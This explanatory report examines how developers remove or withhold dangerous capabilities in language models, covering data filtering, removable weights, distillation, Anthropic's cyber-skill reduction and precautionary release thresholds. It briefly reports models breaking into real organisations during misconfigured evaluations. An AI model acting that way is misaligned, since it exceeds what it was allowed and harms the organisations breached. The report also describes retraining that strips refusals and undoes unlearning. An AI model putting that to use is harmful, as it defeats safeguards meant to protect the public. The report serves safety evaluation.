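### Training against the removed text

A developer who has filtered out a pile of documents can also use them as examples of what not to learn. Glarou and Jaggi interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step of reversed training on the most medical of the removed documents. At 1.03 billion parameters, these were the amounts of PubMed text that brought each model level with the unfiltered one:

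| Method | Tokens of retraining |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with reversed training | 2.09 million |

The advantage of reversed training over plain filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. But every method eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Glarou and Jaggi describe the aim as making the capability harder to acquire.

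The added resistance doesn't show that the model contains less knowledge of the subject than one whose training data was only filtered. The reversed training may just have made the subject harder to learn, as with the unlearned image generators that were slow to relearn handwritten digits.

O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models falsehoods instead. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set in two ways, one with errors a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that altered the text radically, with constant references to school-level cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten documents into the final stage of training. This slowed relearning slightly but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

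Documents containing false biology shouldn't teach a model correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the test. The researchers also wrote each document separately, so the errors may not have formed a coherent set of beliefs. If the models did exploit shortcuts, part of any rise in these scores after retraining on real biology could also come from shortcuts, and the filtered models may have resisted retraining even better than they appeared to.

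### Knowledge in the prompt

A model can use information in its prompt that it did not learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking could not answer properly even when the prompt contained the answer, because the safeguard disrupts how a model processes text on the subject.

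The two defences therefore complement each other, and models with both also resisted several other attacks better than models with only one. But no model withstood retraining combined with supplied documents, because retraining undoes circuit breaking and the documents provide the information that filtering removed.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a filtered model that can repeat what someone has just shown it is likely to offer limited uplift, because a person who can give it a search tool could use the tool directly. This is persuasive if the model only finds and repeats text. Their experiment can't show whether a filtered model does more, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

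A model might also explain a paper that a novice couldn't follow, or combine methods from several papers and adapt them to the equipment at hand. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, both groups of novices could search the internet, and those who also had AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems. Evidently, novices can't always use the text they can find. But nobody had filtered hazardous biology out of those models for the trial, so some of the benefit may have come from what the models had learned in training.

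A trial could separate the two effects by giving three groups of novices a search engine, and also giving the second group a filtered model and the third an unfiltered one. If the second group did no better than the first, the argument about searchable text would hold for models of that strength. None of these studies ran such a trial. The result would also become outdated, because models are getting better at reasoning about long documents and filtering the training data doesn't slow that improvement.

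The weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for approved researchers and offer the model without the database to everyone else.

### Weights that a developer can take out

Training separate filtered and unfiltered models for the public and approved researchers is expensive. Shilov and colleagues get both versions from one training run by reserving a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Text that a classifier confidently labels as biology changes only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero to produce the public version.

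The main advantage of reserving weights for an unwanted subject is that it can compensate for some of the classifier's mistakes. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject tends to change them more than it changes the others. Shilov and colleagues tested this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted subject and leaving a fifth of it, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With the reserved weights removed, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish. With plain filtering, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

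Spanish is much easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from medicine. In the Wikipedia experiment, which had more realistic labels, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of other knowledge. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens, the same as for the stricter filter. The method also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5–6%. Shilov and colleagues expect the resulting model to use documents in the prompt as well as a filtered model would.

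*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own module that the developer can switch on or off. With different modules switched on, one model approximated five models trained on separately filtered data.

These methods require a new training run. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from finished "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They add new experts, train the model so that hazardous text changes only those, then remove them and apply a light round of RMU to what is left. The table gives WMDP biology scores before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary further training, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material:

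| Model | Original score | New method, before → after | RMU alone, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

These models are much larger than those in the filtering experiments, and the contrast with RMU is striking. But the comparison favors the new method more than it appears to. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before the further training, so that those experts could absorb anything related to biology, and took them out again afterwards. A developer can do that before release, but somebody who downloads the public version doesn't have the removable experts, so their retraining would act directly on the remaining weights. The table therefore doesn't show how well the public version would resist such retraining.

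It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from removing knowledge rather than suppressing it. In Intern-S2, taking out the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the round of RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. RMU, which other experiments have shown to suppress knowledge, thus accounted for about 70% of the fall. Intern-S2 was also the model whose score recovered most.

### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

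Lee and colleagues use distillation, in which one model learns by imitating another's outputs. If an unlearned model's hidden knowledge doesn't appear in its outputs, a new model trained only on those outputs has no obvious way to acquire it. They found that a new model with random initial weights learned the wanted behaviour but not the unwanted capability, so what was only suppressed in the first model was close to removed in the second.

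Training a fresh student takes a lot of compute, so they also developed a version called UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trains that copy to imitate the unlearned model. Presumably, adding less noise reduces the training needed but may leave more of the hidden knowledge in the copy. The method also made unlearning more robust on WMDP, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that the models in this work had at most 500 million parameters and were retrained for at most 500 steps. Distillation also passes on whatever remains in the first model's outputs, so the unlearning must first suppress the capability thoroughly.

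### From small models to large ones

The evidence is mixed on whether filtering works better in larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments on models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering held larger models back more, but larger models were also quicker to retrain relative to the computing power used to train them. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, undoing document filtering took 130,000 tokens of text for one model and 100,000 for a model nine times as large.

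Both research groups are cautious about extrapolating. Rathi and Radford suggest that the benefit of filtering could shrink again at some model size, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter or from examples it finds with a search tool. However, they say a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject will reason about it at length, which gives monitoring software more to detect. This helps only when the developer is running the model.

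The kind of capability may matter more than size. A filter selects text by topic, but Rathi and Radford acknowledge that text on a topic isn't always the text that improves a capability. Facts about a particular virus appear in relatively few documents, which a filter can find, but a model learns to plan an experiment or fix a failing program from text throughout the training data. Cyber attacks rely heavily on such skills, and a filter that removed everything useful for finding weaknesses in software would also remove much of what a model needs to write secure software.

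O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and "propensities", such as a tendency to use toxic language. Two earlier studies found that models trained on text without toxic or otherwise harmful content were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small set of documents but not for behaviour that needs no such facts. In their own experiments, they tested only models that had not been trained as chatbots or agents, and only on single factual questions. The results are good evidence that a modest-sized model can lack knowledge of hazardous biology, but much weaker evidence about a large model that can search, run software and check its own work.

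### What developers report

Rathi and Radford wrote in early 2026 that most frontier developers do some basic filtering for safety. Earlier, O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements by companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. They found that none of the companies gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they checked the result.

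How much confidence a claim of filtering deserves depends on those details. A filter aimed at weapons instructions would leave in the ordinary virology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, and the resulting model might score as high on WMDP as an unfiltered one. Without publishing anything hazardous, developers could, for example, report what share of documents they removed and how many relevant ones the filter missed in a labelled sample. They could also train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and report how much retraining it takes to close the gap between them.

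## What happens when a developer holds a capability back in a released model?

Filtering training data works better for facts that appear in a limited set of documents than for hacking skills, which a model can pick up from ordinary code. A developer who wants a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking can instead leave out targeted hacking training, or try to weaken the skill during training. Anthropic reported versions of both in 2026. It also published enough test results to compare three successive models, Claude Opus 4.7 (released in April), Opus 4.8 (May) and Opus 5 (July).

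### An attempt to reduce cyber skills

A week before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic announced that it would limit access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and test new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. In the launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, the company wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce the model's cyber skills more than its other skills. The announcement reports only an attempt and doesn't give the method or the size of any effect, but Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, took it to mean that Anthropic had toned the model down.

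Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag puzzles, had become so easy that it could hardly have revealed a reduction in capability. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its safety tests), Opus 4.7 and its predecessor Opus 4.6 both solved 96% of the puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved all of them. Anthropic dropped Cybench from its next system card. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview was much wider on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks, where they scored 48.6% and 68.6% respectively, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

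The CyberGym benchmark provides better evidence. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model gets a general description of a known weakness in real open-source software and has to trigger it. According to the launch figures reproduced in natural20's newsletter *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, Opus 4.6 scored 73.8% and Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Between the same two models, scores rose from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, and from 53.4% to 64.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Better programmers are normally better hackers, so a flat cyber score alongside rising programming scores is what we would expect if cyber capability had been selectively reduced.

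It could also be ordinary variation. The score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, fell from 83.7% to 79.3% in the same upgrade, and Anthropic did not claim to have held back web research. Also, not every cyber score stayed flat. In another test, a model receives crashes that an earlier model had found in Firefox 147 and tries to turn one into an exploit, a working attack that uses the weakness. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that partial success rose from 22.8% of trials with Opus 4.6 to 45.2% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic later gave 35.2% for Opus 4.7, still a clear increase. Full exploits remained rare, at 0.8% and 1.2%, or two and three trials out of 250.

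Anthropic's efforts may have slowed the growth of some cyber skills, but these scores would also be unsurprising if the efforts had no effect. Finding out would require training a second Opus 4.7 without those efforts.

### Safeguards can hide an increase

Anthropic also released these models with filters that block requests for high-risk cyber help, so a test that leaves them on measures the filters as well as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports CyberGym scores with and without them:

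| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | 73.1% | 78.8% |
| Safeguards on | 7.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.8 was better at hacking, but it looks worse in the second row because the safeguards blocked more of its work. Opus 4.7's 73.1% in the first row is its score with safeguards off, so blocked requests can't explain why the score didn't rise, even though natural20 labels it "throttled".

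The distinction matters because Anthropic lifts some of the blocks for vetted security professionals. Safeguards can also differ between models. Opus 5's largely match those of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, but they let all users search source code for weaknesses, which programmers need to do to fix their own software. They still block searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need. Looser safeguards can raise a score measured with them on, even if the model is no more capable, so all the results below come from tests with safeguards off.

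### Gains without targeted training

The cyber chapter of the Opus 4.8 card doesn't mention any effort to reduce capabilities. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill it shows probably comes from general improvements. This claim, which differs from the one about Opus 4.7, describes training that Anthropic left out rather than an effort to weaken what the model had learned.

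By then Anthropic had dropped CyberGym too, because the best models were close to the maximum score. Four other tests allow comparisons between models:

- **OSS-Fuzz**, Anthropic's own test, gives the model about 830 starting points in open-source software. The model has to find a weakness without any hints about where it is, and then exploit it.
- **ExploitBench** covers 41 known weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model sees the correction that fixed each one, and earns up to 16 "flags" for successive stages of an exploit.
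- **Firefox 147** is the test described above, with 250 trials per model.
- **CyScenarioBench**, from the company Irregular, simulates whole operations with several stages. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

The table combines results from the two cards. Mythos 5 succeeds Mythos Preview. A dash means the cards give no figure.

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
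|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | – | 38.5% | 79.4% | 76.7% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, average flags | 3.66 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 9.90 | 10.80 |
| Firefox, at least partial success | 35.2% | 68.8% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, complete exploits | 1.2% | 8.8% | 52.4% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | – | 24.4% | 33.7% | – | 47.0% |

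(The ExploitBench figures are for the version in which the software urges a model to continue if it stops early. The Opus 4.8 card gives 5.45 for that model, from three trials per weakness instead of five.)

Opus 5 came eight weeks after Opus 4.8. Between the two models, the number of complete Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and the number on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a capability can grow quickly even when the developer does nothing to train it. This is plausible, because building an exploit involves reading unfamiliar code, running it, working out why an attempt failed and trying again. Training a model to complete long programming projects trains all of these skills.

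The capability returned by a different route than relearning. Nobody retrained Opus 4.8 on hacking, and Opus 5 is a new model, so the experiments on unlearned models don't predict what happened here. But a developer who relies on holding a capability back faces a similar problem, because each general upgrade can undo some of the restraint, and earlier test results stop being valid.

Two other factors may have contributed to the rise. Opus 5's training text runs to May 2026, so it may include public discussion of the weaknesses in Firefox and Chrome, which had already been fixed. That can't explain the whole rise, because the score also rose on CyScenarioBench, whose scenarios are new and private. Anthropic may also have applied the kind of active reduction it tried on Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 but not to Opus 5, in which case ending the reduction would account for part of the rise. Anthropic doesn't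 say whether this happened.

### Finding a weakness and exploiting it

Opus 5 found a weakness almost exactly as often as Mythos 5, and that row of the table alone would place it at the frontier. The second row alone would suggest that its developer had held it back, since it produced 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. Both results come from the same test, and both can be correct because finding a weakness and building a complete exploit are different skills.

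The OSS-Fuzz counts are small, and a gap of 4 to 13 is only just larger than chance would readily produce. The Firefox results are stronger evidence. They also show where Opus 5 falls behind, if one asks how often a model that got part of the way went on to finish:

| Model | Trials with at least partial success | Complete exploits | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 88 | 3 | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 172 | 22 | 13% |
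| Opus 5 | 218 | 131 | 60% |
| Mythos Preview | 217 | 177 | 82% |
| Mythos 5 | 225 | 221 | 98% |

In the Firefox test, Opus 5 and the two Mythos models got started about equally often, but Mythos 5 almost always finished and Opus 5 failed to finish in two cases out of five. The model receives the crashes at the start, and partial success means gaining some control over the program, an early stage of exploitation. The test therefore doesn't quite measure the ability to find weaknesses, though Anthropic describes the result as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at this. OSS-Fuzz is the better evidence of that ability.

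Opus 5 lags behind Mythos 5 in building exploits, but the size of the gap depends on the test. Opus 5 produced 75% as many complete exploits as Mythos 5 on ExploitBench (99 against 132), 59% as many on Firefox and 31% as many on OSS-Fuzz. The gap is widest where the model gets the least guidance. ExploitBench supplies the fix that reveals the vulnerability, the Firefox test supplies only crashes, and OSS-Fuzz supplies neither. Three tests are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who ran only ExploitBench would have reported a much smaller gap.

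The comparison also depends on how much time the models get. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real weaknesses, gives each model either two or six hours. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's independent commentary on the card, notes that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 with two hours and fell behind with six. A short test would have missed this difference, which matters to any attacker willing to wait. One flaw in ExploitGym is that the model under test also judges whether its exploits used the intended weakness, so models with different standards could get different scores for the same work.

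Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an earlier case of the same problem. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, so the two models looked similar. Newer tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, then showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. A saturated test can make a held-back model look as capable as frontier models and a real reduction in capability look like a failure.

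Whether finding weaknesses or exploiting them matters more to the hazard depends on who is using the model. An attacker who can write exploits but has no time to search for weaknesses gets nearly as much from Opus 5 as from Mythos 5. A novice needs the model to supply the whole attack, and so gets less from Opus 5. Defenders mostly need to find weaknesses, because they can fix them without exploiting them. Anthropic gives this as its reason for allowing searches in source code.

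### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested early versions of Opus 5 on three practice networks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Its results, which Anthropic reproduces in the card, don't show the lag in exploit building.

Opus 5 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a result AISI considers comparable to those of Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 a few months earlier, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. With only ten attempts, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

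"Doing Life" is a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 got furthest, reaching step 22 of 23, one further than either Mythos model, but it completed fewer steps on average than they did. The best attempt may be more relevant than the average if an attacker can try many times.

The third network, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* notes that an earlier version of that model had failed. Opus 5 captured three of the five flags in its best attempts. On average, Opus 5 got further than Mythos 5, which had built far more Firefox exploits.

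A likely reason for the different ranking is that the practice networks contain faults AISI often finds in real organisations, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker can get far into a network by combining these faults, without writing a difficult new exploit. AISI judges that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access to them, and that the two Mythos models are about equally capable of this. The practice networks had no active defenders, and AISI expects a larger token budget would improve the results.

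CyScenarioBench complicates this explanation. It also tests multi-stage attacks, but Opus 5 scored 33.7% on it and Mythos 5 scored 47.0%. Irregular's scenarios include defensive monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in alertness, and the stronger model may be better at coping with this opposition. With only nine scenarios, the difference could also come from one or two in which Mythos 5 happened to do well.

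Real break-ins support AISI's emphasis on weak security. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. *It was in the system card*, an unsigned onyxdigital blog post, cites Anthropic's statement that Claude did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities during the break-ins. Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills, and the model produced complete exploits in only three of 250 Firefox trials. A low score for building exploits evidently doesn't mean that a model can't break into anything.

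### The missing comparison model

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at building exploits as a deliberate result of leaving out targeted training. The model's card supports a narrower claim, because Anthropic uses the lack of that training to explain where Opus 5's skills came from but doesn't measure how much the training would have improved them.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 can't supply that measurement, because the two models may differ in several ways:

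Gap = effect of the withheld training + effect of all other differences.

The gap on complete Firefox exploits is 88.4 − 52.4 = 36 percentage points. We could attribute all of it to the withheld training only if we knew that Mythos 5 received such training and that no other difference between the models affected the result. The cyber chapter of the card doesn't say how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 had no targeted training either, the whole gap comes from something else. One possible cause is model size, which *Opus 4.7 Part 1* offers as the reason Mythos Preview beat the trend among earlier Claude models.

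Some evidence suggests that general ability doesn't fully explain the gap. Anthropic considers Opus 5 comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and development. On the harder of two tasks that involved speeding up language model training, Opus 5 achieved a 14-fold improvement and Mythos 5 an 8-fold one. Since Opus 5 keeps up in demanding programming but completes far fewer exploits, it probably lacks something specific to exploitation. It may lack targeted training, or it may lack an ability that the Mythos models gained from their size and that other programming tasks rarely require.

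Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out targeted training either. It shows that cyber scores can rise without that training, but not how much further they would have risen with it. The published scores are consistent with the training bringing Opus 5 up to 88% on Firefox, which would mean that leaving it out had a large effect, or only to 55%, which would mean that nearly all of the difference from Mythos 5 has another cause.

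Any effect may also be short-lived. In July, Opus 5 was behind Mythos Preview, a model from April, on complete Firefox exploits (52.4% against 70.8%), but slightly ahead on ExploitBench flags. If the lag comes from withheld training, general progress may make up for it within a few months. The lag also reduces the hazard only from people who can't get the same help elsewhere. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on which Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%, although AISI cautions that such tests don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users of a model can do.

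A developer could learn much more from two experiments. In the first, it would take one model shortly before release, give one copy the targeted cyber training and another copy the same amount of unrelated training, and compare them on the same tests. The difference in their scores would be the effect of withholding the cyber training. In the second, it would train the copy that hadn't received the cyber training on a small set of exploit-building tasks and record how quickly it caught up. If a few dozen examples closed most of the gap, the developer had left out only the last step of teaching the capability. Anthropic reports neither experiment in the cyber chapters of its system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

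## What do evaluators do when a capability returns or the measures disagree?

Developers have to decide how to release a model before anyone has settled what its test scores mean. Anthropic makes these decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. The companies wrote these policies and can change them, so most of their rules are voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models.

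### When nobody can rule out the danger

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required strict protections against misuse and theft, called "AI Safety Level 3", for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections as a "precautionary, provisional action" because it could not clearly rule the capability out.

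Normally a developer would want evidence of danger before restricting a model, but under the precautionary rule it needs evidence of safety before leaving the restrictions off. Anthropic still released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2, because its relevant abilities had not improved enough. Opus 4 had done better on tasks about acquiring viruses, and several outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before, but Anthropic ruled out that it needed Level 4.

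The rule makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary safeguard. If P is the probability that a model is dangerous, safeguards are worth their cost when

P > C(needless safeguards) / [C(needless safeguards) + C(missed danger)],

where each C is the cost of making that mistake. If missing a real danger is 99 times as costly as adding safeguards for nothing, the developer should add them whenever P is above 1%. Nobody has reliable figures for these costs. But in the earlier invented example, a low score still left a 29% chance of a hidden capability, which is nowhere near good enough on these terms.

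Two months after the release of Opus 4, OpenAI followed the same rule with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports biology results that pointed in different directions:

- On 350 virology troubleshooting questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the human average of 40%.
- On repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it beat earlier models but fell short of the median expert, who scored 42%.
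- On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5.
- Seven experts gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried, but they also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

Some of the disagreement came from the testing itself. While SecureBio was running two of its tests, the agent apparently stopped working through long chains of searches and began answering after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores dropped below o3's. Web access can instead inflate scores, because a model that looks up an answer gets credit for working it out.

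OpenAI found no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of "High" capability, but it activated the safeguards for that level anyway. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model across it. Suppose a threshold is ten points away, each new model gains two points, and the test has a margin of error of three. No model would be measurably better than its predecessor, yet the fifth would reach the threshold. OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking as High for the same reason.

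Outsiders have mostly approved. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in its decision on Opus 4, though they did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that AI can help amateurs build biological weapons. The rule is meant for cases like this, where tests make the danger plausible but cannot settle whether it is real.

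Precaution weakens the incentive to find out more. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says that once the necessary safeguards are in place, determining exactly whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less, and it may discuss the question in less detail. Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, where 0.80 marks notable capability. It also scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22%. Anthropic still finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model can significantly help people with known weapons. It treats Opus 5 as if it can, because the model is broadly more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already treated this way.

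That is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but a series of models can all be given the same precautionary label without anyone finding out whether it was warranted for the first one.

### Why Anthropic ranked Opus 5 below its scores

Anthropic has a second threshold, which covers chemical and biological weapons that don't exist yet. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 does not cross this threshold, although Opus 5 scored about the same as the stronger Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests.

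Two of the automated tests came from a partnership with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predicts the values for other sequences and then designs new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Opus 5 scored above the 75th percentile of this group at both prediction and design, and did about as well as Mythos 5 or slightly better. In the other test, the model predicts which altered forms of a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in all five versions of that test.

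The opposing evidence came from a small experiment in running a research project. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, a protein that regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Mythos 5 had one attempt and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 had two attempts, at different effort settings, and kept getting stuck checking its own work. In one attempt, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and went silent for the last eight hours.

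There are good reasons to count such evidence. Developing a new weapon would be a long, open-ended project with few clear signs of success, whereas the automated tests are short and well defined. Active Site's laboratory trial had already shown that models with excellent written scores may help people much less than the scores suggest. The RNA test also gives Anthropic's view some support, because Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on every measure but one when the models had 24 hours and could study graded reports of earlier attempts.

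But three attempts are very few. Suppose that both models had the same probability p of completing the project. The chance that Mythos 5 would succeed once and Opus 5 would fail twice is

p × (1 − p)²,

which reaches about 15% when p is one third. Equally capable models could therefore easily have produced this result.

Anthropic also handled the two kinds of evidence differently. For the automated tests, it reported the highest score that any version of Opus 5 achieved, to estimate the most the model could do. In the protein experiment, it used an early version's failures as evidence about the finished model.

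The type of failure also matters, because a model that wastes hours on checking may well have the necessary knowledge, and a supervisor could tell it to move on. Goemans and colleagues would probably call at least the eight-hour silence a spurious failure, meaning one that reveals little about ability. The threshold concerns a well-resourced team working with the model, so a test without human intervention may underestimate the danger.

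More thorough tests could have helped, but Anthropic ran no sessions with expert testers and no trials with human participants in this area. It says expensive tests were unnecessary because Opus 5 does not push the frontier beyond Mythos 5. That reasoning is partly circular, because those tests might have shown whether Opus 5 was the weaker model. The comparison also places Opus 5 below the threshold only if Mythos 5 is below the threshold, so any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

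Outsiders can check the automated scores more easily than the evidence that outweighed them. Dyno graded the RNA results and scored the predictions about the virus. Anthropic's account of the protein experiment mentions no outside grader, and nobody outside the company can repeat it without the early version of Opus 5. Ho and Berg had found a year earlier that readers mostly had to take developers' biology results on trust. They pointed out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since finding a danger means extra work and delay.

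The same thing is happening in Anthropic's assessment of AI research skills. The company used to rely on "rule-out" tasks, where failure meant that a model could not greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them. It now depends mostly on its staff's experience working with the model and on internal measures of progress, which it publishes only in part for competitive reasons.

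Developers can reasonably drop a saturated test. But if they treat low scores as reassurance and respond to high scores by looking for other evidence, testing can hardly ever lead them to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. They could avoid this by writing down, before testing, which results would lead them to that conclusion.

Judgement should be able to override scores, because scores are known to mislead. The published evidence supports the modest conclusion that an early version of Opus 5 was unreliable on long, unsupervised projects. It doesn't rule out that a skilled team could get as much from Opus 5 as from Mythos 5. With Opus 4, Anthropic asked whether it could rule a capability out. By that standard, the case for clearing Opus 5 on novel weapons looks weak. Testing the finished model several times, with a scientist on hand to help when it gets stuck in loops, would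 either make the case much stronger or overturn it.

### Testing the version an attacker would use

A model can score misleadingly low because it refuses to answer, so developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which haven't been trained to refuse. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 and Opus 5, and OpenAI did it for ChatGPT agent. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave decision-makers a single report of the scores from every version. Different versions were strongest in different subjects, so the scores of any one version could have understated what the model could do.

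If a model regains an unlearned capability after a little further training, evaluators should rate it by the score it regained, provided an attacker could have taught it everything it learned in that training. The model then needs the same safeguards as one that never went through unlearning.

A helpful-only version doesn't refuse dangerous questions, but if the developer has also used unlearning, it may still appear to lack the knowledge to answer them. To test for relapse, evaluators then need a version from before the unlearning, or they have to retrain the model and check whether the knowledge returns.

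### Retraining an open model before its release

OpenAI carried out the best-documented test of this kind before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence of what a model could do after people modify it.

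The researchers imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one like it from scratch. As such an attacker might, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its other abilities. They also made two versions as capable as they could, one at biology, with a web browser and specialist practice questions, and the other at hacking.

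The biology training data included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry. Feng and colleagues might object that such training supplies information rather than recovering it. This doesn't matter for OpenAI's purpose, because the questions are public and an attacker could train on them too.

On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it on material made for this skill. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

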